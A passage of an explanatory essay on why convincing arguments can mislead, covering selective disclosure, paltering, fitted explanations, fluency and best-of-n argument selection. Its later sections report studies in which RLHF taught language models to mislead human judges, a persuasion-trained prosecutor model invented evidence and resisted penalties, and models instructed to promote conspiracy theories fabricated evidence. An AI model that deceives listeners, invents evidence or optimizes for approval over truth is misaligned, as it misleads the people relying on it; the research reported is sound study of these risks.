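Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed good numbers but withheld bad ones, and that many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The senders seem to have understood this. Their stated beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average and closely related to how much each sender withheld. For example, if receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5, a sender with a 2 earns more by saying nothing.

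The receivers made this mistake without repeated feedback. Someone who learns the hidden number after every round can discover that it is usually low. People who hear arguments rarely get such regular feedback, because an arguer who left something out has no reason to admit it later. In the experiment, receivers could easily see when a sender had declined to answer. Real arguments are messier, so silence should be harder to interpret.

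One possible cause is that receivers do not consider what the sender would have done with each of the other numbers. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a later experiment based on this idea. People often do better on problems with several possibilities when the presentation helps them think about each one, so a receiver might interpret a seller's silence better when shown which of several attributes he reveals and which he hides.

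### Filling the silence with something true

An arguer can also make an omission hard to notice. Suppose a woman who is buying a house asks whether the cellar floods, and the owner replies, "We put in a new pump last spring, and it was bone dry all summer." Both statements are true, but the cellar floods every winter. If he had refused to answer, she might have become suspicious. Instead, she thinks he has answered her question.

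*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". It differs from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which passively leaves out something relevant. Todd Rogers told the Harvard Gazette (*Deceiving with the truth*, 2014) that a palterer knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion. The owner would not have been paltering if he had sincerely believed that the new pump had solved the problem, but the buyer would still have ended up with a wet cellar.

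Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, with more than 1,750 participants according to Time. The NZ Herald reports that they asked experienced negotiators on an executive course at Harvard Business School whether they paltered, meaning misled others with true statements, and 52% said they did. Participants considered paltering more ethical than lying outright or passively leaving out relevant information. Rogers thought this might lead people to palter too much, because they would wrongly expect the other side to be as forgiving.

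An earlier version of *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) found that paltering can help negotiators get a better deal, but at a risk to the negotiation and to their reputation. Their reputation suffers only if the other side finds out, and a listener who can't check the claim may never find out.

Francesca Gino, one of the paltering paper's five authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies, so readers may want to give this paper's exact figures less weight. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page where the authors can record where the data for each study in the paper came from. The definition of paltering and the fact that people can mislead with true statements don't depend on the figures. A later experiment found that a chatbot restricted to true statements could also mislead people.

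### Explanations that fit facts the listener already knows

An arguer doesn't always need to hide facts, because a listener may have all the relevant ones and rely on the arguer only to explain what they mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who explain facts that both sides have already seen. In one example, a presidential candidate does badly in the early vote in Iowa and tells donors, "They pick corn in Iowa and presidents in New Hampshire." The donors already know the result, and he wants them to think it doesn't matter.

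In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, the listener compares the explanations on offer and adopts the one that makes the known facts most probable. They call an explanation a "model" and this probability its *fit*. The listener can judge explanations but cannot invent them, much as an audience can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write one.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example is an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The investor starts with the view that all six have the same chance of success, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume this view is correct. Given the first five results, it implies a 57% chance that the sixth company will succeed.

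The entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The entrepreneur's friend wants the investor to put money in, so he says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure and only the last three companies are relevant. On this explanation, the sixth company has an 80% chance of success. The explanation is false, but the investor prefers it because it makes the record five times as probable. The probability of two failures followed by three successes is 8.3% if the chance of success changed after the second company and 1.7% if it didn't.

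To avoid this mistake, an investor could ask how easily the friend would have found such a story if nothing had changed. Three successes and two failures can come in ten orders, all equally likely if the chance of success stayed the same. In five of them, the friend can pick a moment of change that fits the record better than the truth does and makes the next company look more promising. So with a record of three successes in five, he would have a convincing story half the time even if nothing had changed.

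The ratio of 5 is also calculated as if the friend had guessed the moment of change, but he chose it after seeing the results. The change could have come at any of four points. If the investor considers them equally likely in advance, the average fit is 3.8%, and the ratio in favour of *some* change falls from 5 to 2.3. An investor who thinks that one entrepreneur in ten changes like this should raise that estimate from 10% to only about 20%. Scientists face the same problem when they find a pattern in data they already have, and some now deal with it by preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis before collecting the data.

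A good fit does limit the persuader in one way. Bayes' theorem implies that

belief after the facts ≤ belief before the facts ÷ fit of the explanation

because the belief after the facts equals the belief before them, times the probability of the facts if the belief is true, divided by the fit, and no probability can be more than 1. So an explanation that makes the facts unsurprising cannot change the listener's mind very much.

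Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with someone who claims that a basketball player must be the next LeBron James because he made a free throw. Suppose the listener's ordinary explanation gives a made free throw a probability of 75%. A rival explanation has to fit the free throw at least as well, so it can raise the probability of any belief by at most a third. A listener who thought the player had a one-in-a-million chance of being the next LeBron James will still put the chance very close to one in a million.

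The limit is much weaker when the true explanation fits the facts badly. In the startup example the truth has a fit of 1 in 60, so a rival that fits only as well could in principle multiply a belief by 60. Any particular record of a random process is improbable, even to someone who understands the process perfectly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam therefore expect this kind of persuasion to work especially well in financial markets, where a persuader can invite people to find patterns in noise.

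This is also why a truthful rival may not protect the listener. The investor already had the true explanation and gave it up because the other one fitted better, so hearing it again from an honest adviser would not have helped. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that listeners often believe the wrong story over the true one. The wrong story has a further advantage when the facts contradict what the listener expected, because a false story that agrees with those expectations can be more convincing than a true one that doesn't. An honest adviser may even do better by giving a false explanation that fits the past closely and leads to the right belief. Competition between persuaders with their own interests, by contrast, tends to leave listeners close to their original beliefs.

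More data may not help either. A longer record gives the friend more points at which he can claim that everything changed, though facts with only one plausible explanation do limit what he can claim. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume listeners who are more naive than many real ones. These listeners do not ask whether the persuader looked at the facts before choosing his story, and they have no prior opinion about how likely each explanation is. But when Schwartzstein and Sunderam make them more suspicious of biased persuaders, or let them average the explanations instead of choosing the best one, the main results stay broadly the same.

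A persuader who has to speak before the facts come in may still be able to mislead if he can offer several explanations at once. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who cannot control or know what the listener will observe but can supply one or more ways of interpreting it in advance. A fund manager might tell clients that a good year will prove his skill, and that a bad year will prove the market has mispriced the shares he holds and is about to correct itself. Either explanation might sound reasonable after the year it was meant for, but a client who accepts both will want to invest more whatever happens.

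### When the listener does not know the arguer's rule

The calculations about coins and drug studies assume that the listener knows how the arguer chose what to say, but listeners usually have to guess. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that this is difficult even for an ideal reasoner, and that no computer program could do it in every case.

In simplified form, his argument concerns a listener who hears a speaker make one mathematical statement after another. It seems reasonable to want the listener to trust the speaker's honesty and so never expect a false statement, to be open-minded enough to give at least a small chance to any series of statements that could all be true together, and to have beliefs that obey the rules of logic. But such a listener would have to give some chance to every next statement that is consistent with the earlier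 ones and no chance to any that contradicts them, which would separate every consistent set of statements from every inconsistent one. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can do this once the statements include ordinary arithmetic.

The proof applies to a listener who tries to allow for everything a speaker might say, now or later, and every reason he might have for saying it, not to someone considering three possible rules for reporting coin flips. Real listeners can only work with a few guesses about the speaker's rule for what to report, but rough guesses can still be useful.

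Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that the company ran one study or chose the best of 20. If the drug works, the chance of seeing a good study is the average of 80% and 100%, which is 90%. If it is useless, the chance is the average of 5% and 64%, or about 35%. The ratio is 2.6, much closer to the 1.6 for the best of 20 than to the 16 for a single study, because a useless drug is far more likely to produce a good study when the company can choose. Even if the doctor thinks there is only a 10% chance that the company chose from 20, the ratio is about 7.5, less than half of 16.

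## Why sound and unsound arguments can feel equally convincing

Bad arguments often feel worse than good ones, but the feeling also depends on the wording, the speaker's confidence and the amount of technical detail. An arguer can improve all of these without finding out whether the claim is true, so the feeling can mislead a listener who doesn't know how the arguer chose what to say.

### What listeners respond to

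Psychologists call how easy information feels to take in *fluency*. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes experiments in which people more readily believed ideas that were familiar and statements in a more legible font.

It makes some sense to trust what feels easy, because people often find a subject easy when they have experience of it, and experience tends to go with accuracy. Nguyen cites a calculation by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach that fluency is a good guide for someone who meets more true statements than false ones. Suppose that 100 claims feel familiar to a listener, and 80 of them are true. If advertisers repeat 100 other claims, all false, until those feel familiar too, the chance that a familiar claim is true falls from 80% to 40% (80 of 200). The listener won't notice the change, because the claims feel just as familiar as before.

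Detail can also make an explanation more appealing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) lists findings that people prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or add an empty label. A student doctor in a Molière play uses such a label when he says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it sends people to sleep. Extra causes can make an explanation less likely to be right, because the chance that three things all happened cannot be higher than the chance that any one of them did.

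People also take a speaker's confidence as a cue that he is right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier note in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014) that the most confident member of a group may impose an answer on the others whether it is right or wrong. Confidence is evidence only if the speaker tends to be less confident when he is mistaken. But people can go on believing their mistakes, as Voevodsky did with his false theorem for more than twenty years.

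Someone who argues fluently may not understand the subject. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) describes debates between people and a language model that followed a set of debating rules, after which 11% of the people said they had changed their minds. Other language models then scored the transcripts, and their scores often differed from human annotators' judgments on basic matters, such as whether a speaker had given any reasons. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a speaker can argue convincingly without understanding the subject. Their evidence is thin, because they held only 28 of these debates and the models that did badly at scoring were not the ones that had debated.

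### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested whether irrelevant technical information makes people less critical of an explanation. They described 18 psychological findings and wrote a good and a bad explanation for each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

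Each explanation also came in a version that mentioned brain scans and named the frontal lobe circuits responsible. The added text was the same for the good and the bad explanation and did not help explain why people make the mistake. The bad explanations are extreme examples of truth-independent arguments because they only restate the result, which anyone can do with any result.

Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts to rate how satisfying they found the explanations, on a scale from −3 to 3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. But the irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students. Experts did not find bad explanations more satisfying when neuroscience was added, and they found good explanations less satisfying.

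Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect but found it to be modest. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, report two of them. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
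|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the neuroscience barely helped the bad explanation and made the good one look worse. The students took part in yearly classes from 2008 to 2022, and results varied so much between classes that a stable pattern appeared only after about 400 ratings. All three original groups were much smaller than that.

The second study tested all 18 findings online with 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. As in the original study, irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of people with less expertise, but Väth and colleagues did not find that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. On the original seven-point scale, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference given that the bad ones explained nothing. Even some experts gave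 bad explanations a 2 or a 3.

Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which found a mild effect across 60 experiments with 13,800 participants. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfied they were with an explanation than when they rated how convincing it was or gave a jury verdict. So irrelevant neuroscience may increase people's sense of understanding more than it changes their decisions.

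Length explains part of the appeal of explanations that cite neuroscience. In an experiment by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 2015), 322 people found longer explanations more satisfying, though several studies have found that length alone does not account for the appeal. People's existing opinions matter too. In a study by Scurich and Shniderman (*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, 2014), people who read a newspaper article about neuroscience research judged the research sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same research when it didn't.

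The related claim that pictures of brains make an argument more persuasive has held up less well. The claim was itself appealing and many people came to believe it, but Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little evidence for it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the original experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people and concluded that a brain image has little or no effect on how persuasive an argument is.

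### How an arguer can manufacture clarity

In his main argument, Nguyen suggests that people often treat the feeling of understanding, which he calls *clarity*, as a sign that they have thought about a question enough. They need some such sign because they don't have time to investigate every question fully. They keep investigating while they feel confused and move on once the matter seems clear. An arguer who makes a false claim feel clear can therefore get listeners to stop investigating before they find out what is wrong with it.

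Nguyen works out how someone might do this by asking what real understanding is like. People who understand a subject see how its facts fit together, can explain new cases quickly, and can pass their understanding on to others. They also enjoy the moment when everything falls into place. So a manipulator should offer a system with simple categories and a ready explanation for whatever comes up. The system doesn't have to work well, as long as people stop examining it early. Nguyen compares it to a Potemkin village, which needs only the fronts of houses if nobody goes inside.

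Manipulators also have an advantage over honest arguers, who have to include the real complications of a subject like the economy or the climate. Manipulators can leave out whatever would make their account less satisfying.

Nguyen takes one of his examples, the world view of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, from a study by Kathleen Jamieson and Joseph Cappella. In this world view, politics is a struggle between Limbaugh's side and an organised, malevolent opposition. A follower who wonders why so many journalists and scientists disagree with Limbaugh can immediately answer that they belong to the opposition. Nguyen also quotes a believer in a flat Earth who says that the universe is "now more manageable".

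An explanation that works this easily is weak evidence for the theory behind it. If scientists had agreed with Limbaugh, his followers could have said that even his enemies had to admit he was right. The theory can explain agreement and disagreement equally well, so neither supports it. But a follower still has the experience of explaining one event after another.

Nobody has to intend this effect. Nguyen's other main example is measurement, such as the Human Development Index, which sums up a country's quality of life in one number. Officials often have good reasons to want such numbers, but the numbers can make a complicated matter feel settled.

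Nguyen thinks the danger is greatest where mistakes are hard to see. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges will find out when their bridges fall, but someone with a bad theory of morality or society may never get such a clear signal. Nie (2024) adds in *The dark side of clarity* that an experience of clarity may sometimes compel a person to believe something.

Nguyen presents his view as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. His main argument for it is that it gives a single explanation for many observations from psychology, history and sociology. A suspicious reader might reply that such a broad explanation is just what produces a feeling of clarity. The case is weakest on how often the feeling misleads people, because Nguyen does not try to measure how many of the arguments people find clear are false.

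### When the person with the right answer convinces the group

Other researchers think listeners are much better at judging arguments than this suggests. In 2010 Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues used the term *epistemic vigilance* for the abilities that protect people from being misled by others, such as judging whether a speaker is trustworthy and whether a message fits what they already know. They argued that people must have such abilities, because if listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile.

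Mercier and Sperber told ProSocial World (2018) that people are biased and lazy when they produce their own reasons, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's. Their main evidence is that in small groups working on a problem, whoever has the best solution is much more likely to convince the rest.

Mercier illustrates this with a puzzle. Peter is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Henry. Peter is married and Henry is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, although it is tempting to say we can't tell because we don't know whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Henry, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Peter, who is married, is looking at her.

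After people had answered such problems, Trouche and colleagues gave them an argument against their answer. Many switched to the correct answer, although the argument didn't indicate how confident its author was. In further experiments, people worked on problems alone and then in groups. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident.

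In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a surprising correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. So people seem to have responded to the reasons they heard in discussion.

Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* says discussion seems to help when group members disagree but share an incentive to find the answer. A barrister and a jury don't share that incentive, since the barrister wants to win.

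Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis had set out in 1986 when a group should be able to settle on a correct answer. They called a problem *demonstrable* to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- The group agrees on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
- The group has enough information to solve the problem.
- Members who did not find the answer can recognise that it is correct when someone proposes it.
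- A member who has the answer has the ability, the time and the motivation to demonstrate it.

The puzzle about Linda meets all of them. Plato's Assembly did not meet them, because its members knew no medicine and could not recognise the better doctor's reasons as better. Even professional mathematicians may be unable to recognise a correct answer, as happened with Simpson's counterexample to Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem.

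These conditions explain how Nguyen and Mercier can both be right. People are good at recognising a correct solution to a puzzle when each step is short enough to check and uses only facts they already have. Followers of a conspiracy theory can't check its claims about secret meetings, and they reject most of the people who could. Experiments on puzzles are therefore little evidence that people can recognise a good argument when they can't check it. Researchers who study whether correct arguments prevail naturally choose problems with provable answers, where correct arguments are most likely to prevail.

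### The circular definition of a strong argument

Other research seems to show that people follow good arguments when they think carefully. It began with the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who proposed that people respond mainly to a message's arguments when they are motivated and able to think about it, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise.

Reimer, Hertwig and Sipek (2012), in *Probabilistic Persuasion*, describe an experiment published by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman in 1981. Students heard a recording in favour of requiring all undergraduates to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half heard that the exam would start the following year, so it might affect them, and half that it would start in ten years. The recording came from either a national commission on education or a local high school, and its arguments were either strong or weak. Students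 responded mostly to the source when the exam was ten years away, but only to the quality of the arguments when it might affect them.

Whether this result shows that paying attention brings people closer to the truth depends on what "strong" means. Researchers in this tradition usually write a range of arguments, test them on a separate group of people, and label the best-received ones strong. As Reimer and colleagues point out, this measures quality only by the raters' subjective judgment, without a theory of what makes an argument good. So the experiment found that arguments that appealed to one group of students also persuaded a second group, if the second group was paying attention. It could not show that careful students got closer to the truth, because nobody had established whether the exam was a good idea.

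Suppose a researcher used the same procedure to sort explanations of psychological findings, with novices as the judges. A circular explanation might well score higher with irrelevant brain science than without it. The researcher would then label that version the stronger argument because novices had rated it higher, and later find that attentive novices prefer stronger arguments.

The experiment still suggests that involved students paid attention to what the message said rather than who had sent it. But only an experiment that defines an argument's quality independently of its persuasiveness can show whether listeners are sensitive to that quality. Weisberg and colleagues did this by making the bad explanations circular, and Trouche and colleagues did it by using problems with a right answer. Other experimenters have compared arguments for true claims with arguments for false ones.

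### Choosing the most convincing of several arguments

An arguer can take advantage of listeners by trying several arguments and keeping the one that persuades them, even without a theory of clarity or fluency.

Suppose we score how convincing a listener finds different arguments. Arguments for true claims score 1 on average, and arguments for false claims score 0. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This listener's feelings are quite informative. If she hears one argument of each kind, the one for the true claim will convince her more 76% of the time.

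Now suppose the person arguing for the false claim writes four arguments, tests them on people who react as the listener does, and uses the best. The best of four scores about 1.03 on average, slightly more than the average of 1 for the honest arguer's single argument. The listener now finds the true claim more convincing only about half the time, although she judges each argument as well as before. If the honest arguer also writes four and uses the best, his average rises to 2.03 and the gap of 1 returns.

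The table shows what happens if the listener counts an argument as convincing when it scores more than 1:

| What the arguers do | Average score, true claim | Average score, false claim | Convincing if true | Convincing if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their only argument | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 16% | 3.2 |
| Only the arguer for the false claim uses the best of four | 1.00 | 1.03 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
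| Both use the best of four | 2.03 | 1.03 | 94% | 50% | 1.9 |

In the last row, the gap between the averages is as large as it was at first, but a convincing argument is weaker evidence because almost everyone can now produce one. The listener can correct for this by requiring a higher score. If she counts only scores above 2, half of the true claims pass but only 9% of the false ones, a ratio of 5.7.

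A higher standard won't help if one side tries much harder than the other. If the honest arguer makes one attempt while his opponent picks the best of 20 attempts, the argument for a true claim has a 16% chance of scoring above 2, and the argument for a false claim has a 37% chance. The ratio of true to false is 0.43, so a very convincing argument should make the listener less confident in the claim. Effort can be this uneven because a person with a weak case and a lot of money at stake has a strong incentive to rehearse, while someone with good evidence may see no need to.

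This kind of selection can happen even if everyone is honest. If a hundred people sincerely argue for a false claim in a hundred ways, others will repeat the versions they find convincing, and most listeners will hear only those.

### Training language models to persuade

Developers select for convincingness on a much larger scale when they train a language model on people's reactions. The model produces many answers, someone scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

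In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training models to give answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they used it to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs, then asked people with limited time to judge whether the answers were correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

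In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (October 2026) reported what happens when persuasion is the goal. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor, restricted to a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and, after each of three rounds, stated how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction.

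Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised a stubborn juror's chance of convicting by 49 percentage points from a starting point of 10%. After training, it raised that chance by 86 points. But the prosecutors also invented more evidence after training, going from about one unsupported claim per trial to more than six. In an 1804 case, a man had killed someone in white clothes during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. One of the prosecutors' invented claims was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

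The tactics most closely associated with changing the juror's belief included misrepresenting the evidence, making up evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind, but also some legitimate ones, such as appeals to logic. The reward measured only the change in belief, so it did not distinguish legitimate tactics from the others.

The prosecutors' false claims were not always deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues later asked them whether the invented claims were true, they often answered yes, and more training made them worse at recognising the inventions. They made this mistake more often when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. A juror who asked such a prosecutor whether it believed its own evidence might therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

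It is unclear how far these results apply to people. The juror was a language model, and the same model also judged which tactics the prosecutor had used. A human juror might have noticed more of the inventions or reacted badly to being pressed.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the prosecutors which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but they went back to those tactics as training continued. Extra training made them almost perfect at recognising invented claims but hardly reduced their use of forbidden tactics. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting the number per trial by more than half, though these prosecutors' persuasiveness also improved less. The penalty reduced threats and pressure more than distortion of the facts. It also relied on a judge that could compare every statement with the full list of evidence, which a listener who can't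 check the claim doesn't have.

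## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Being convinced is good evidence for a claim only if true claims convince people much more often than false ones do. Experimenters can measure this by having someone argue for both kinds of claim and counting how often each kind convinces people. The *truth advantage* is the extra persuasion, if any, that comes from arguing for a true claim rather than a false one.

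Everyday comparisons are misleading because true and false claims usually come from different people. A doctor may convince more patients than a crystal healer, but she also has the backing of a hospital and years of practice at explaining illness. A fair test has the same person argue both sides to comparable listeners, with each listener randomly assigned to hear one side. It also needs claims whose truth is known to the experimenter but not to the listeners.

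Dividing the rate at which true claims persuade by the rate at which false claims persuade gives a likelihood ratio. If the ratio is only slightly above one, researchers may easily detect the advantage of true claims in an experiment, but a listener may still learn little about whether a claim is true from finding it persuasive.

### Reasons to expect an advantage and reasons to doubt it

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) review research on persuasion by language models and ask whether "truth will out" at three scales: one arguer talking to one listener, a debate between two arguers, and a society full of arguments.

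True claims may persuade better than false ones for several reasons. True explanations are consistent with each other, while someone defending a false claim may have to hide contradictions. For example, a man who falsely claims to have been in Paris has to invent a hotel and a journey that agree with each other and with the train timetable. True explanations also fit what people have already observed. Human reasoning may also have evolved partly to catch misleading claims, as Sperber and Mercier believe.

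These reasons apply only if the listener has something to compare the argument with. A false alibi that contradicts the timetable can fool a listener who doesn't know the timetable.

Jones and Bergen also mention jury theorems, which show how a group can be more reliable than its members. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. So even a small truth advantage could matter a great deal to a society. But people who have all heard the same misleading argument tend to make the same mistake, so the majority may be no more reliable than one person.

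The main reason to doubt that true claims persuade better is that an honest arguer has to stick to the facts, while a dishonest one can start from false premises, reason badly, and choose whatever the listener will find intuitive or comforting. Jones and Bergen's example is young-earth creationism, the belief that God created the Earth within the last several thousand years. It may stay popular because it seems more intuitive than evolution, gives people a sense of purpose, and is hard to give up in communities where most people believe it.

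### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. They then had a text conversation with a language model instructed either to promote the theory or to debunk it, and rated their confidence again. Conversations typically took five to ten minutes.

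An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so when the model debunked a theory, it was nearly always arguing for the truth. Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o given extra training to remove its safeguards, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both, the instructions let the model invent evidence. Study 3 also used the standard version but told it to make only accurate claims.

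| | Model | Change in belief after promotion | Change in belief after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Study 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Study 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

In the first two studies, the model was about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them. The small differences could easily be due to chance. Given the margins of error, any advantage for the truth was probably no more than about 1 point in Study 1 and 3.6 points in Study 2.

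One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and invented supporting evidence. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99% confident and was calling for people to stand up to those in power.

Debunking did produce more very large changes in Study 1, moving 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. At face value, someone whose belief has just moved that far is 2.3 times as likely to have heard the true side as the false one. But the scale may explain part of the difference, because participants started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65 could drop by 40 points but not rise by 40.

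Costello and colleagues also tested whether they could undo the false beliefs. After each conversation promoting a false belief, they told participants that the model might have used false information. A second model then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% confident about the aircraft ended at 10%. This is encouraging, but participants learned straight away that the first model had probably misled them. People outside an experiment rarely get such a warning, and the design doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the rebuttal.

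### Restricting the arguer to accurate claims

When the model could use only accurate claims, debunking worked about as well as before, but promotion lost roughly two thirds of its effect.

In about 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote the theory, it failed to do so at all, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, the model tried to promote the theory, but its effect was about 7.6 points, only 64% of its effect in Study 2.

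Promotion raised belief by 7.3 points less in Study 3 than in Study 2. Based on these figures, weaker arguments account for roughly 4.3 points of that difference, and conversations where the model did not promote the theory account for the other 3. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to refusals, but by this estimate the weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

To measure the effect of requiring accuracy when the model complies, Costello and colleagues compared only the conversations in which it promoted the theory or would have done so if asked. Debunking was ahead by about 3 points, a barely statistically significant difference in an analysis they label exploratory. So an arguer who had to be accurate found it harder to support a false conclusion, but could often still do it.

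Costello and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *local* truth, which is whether each claim in an argument is true, from *global* truth, which is whether its conclusion is true. An arguer who palters chooses true statements that create a false impression, so the claims can be true while the conclusion is false. Even when the model was free to lie, only about a quarter of its claims in favour of a theory were clearly false. Among the conversations in which the model promoted a theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. Another language model checked the claims, so it may have missed some errors.

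The same data show how much a listener could learn by checking one claim. In Study 2, 22.8% of the model's claims were false when it promoted a theory and 4.5% when it debunked one. A claim picked at random was therefore about 5 times as likely to be false if the model was promoting a false theory. Finding an accurate claim would be only weak evidence that the model was debunking one, because accurate claims were only about 1.2 times as likely in that case. In Study 3, where the model had to be accurate, a false claim was only 1.5 times as likely when the model was promoting a theory.

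### Differences between models

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues told each of four leading models at the time to promote a theory. The models had their normal safeguards but were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
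| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and sometimes refused. The other three models mostly followed the instruction. Claude and Grok moved belief somewhat further when promoting theories than when debunking them, while Gemini moved it further when debunking. Debunking moved belief by 17.1 points for Claude, 18.5 for Grok and 25.3 for Gemini.

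Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign here that lying more made a model more convincing.

If every arguer behaved like GPT-5.2, listeners would rarely hear a convincing argument for a false claim, so a convincing argument would be much stronger evidence that its claim is true. But someone who wants to mislead people can choose a different model.

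### What people would pass on

Participants in Study 4 also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would post in support by about 9 points, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and Gemini's effect was smaller.

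So the true side had a clear advantage in what people were willing to repeat, but not in what they believed. That advantage was just as large among participants whose beliefs had not moved in the model's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing something that might be false, perhaps because it could damage their reputation.

If people behave this way outside the experiment, a friend's decision to pass on an argument is weak evidence that it is true. But nobody in the study published anything, and stated intentions only roughly predict what people do.

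### Conflicting results on how listeners rated the models

In Studies 1 and 2, participants thought more highly of the model that promoted a theory than of the debunking model, which doesn't fit with the paper's other results. In Study 1, for example, they rated the promoting model's arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, against 3.84 for the debunking model's. They also said the promoting model gave them more new information and was less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased.

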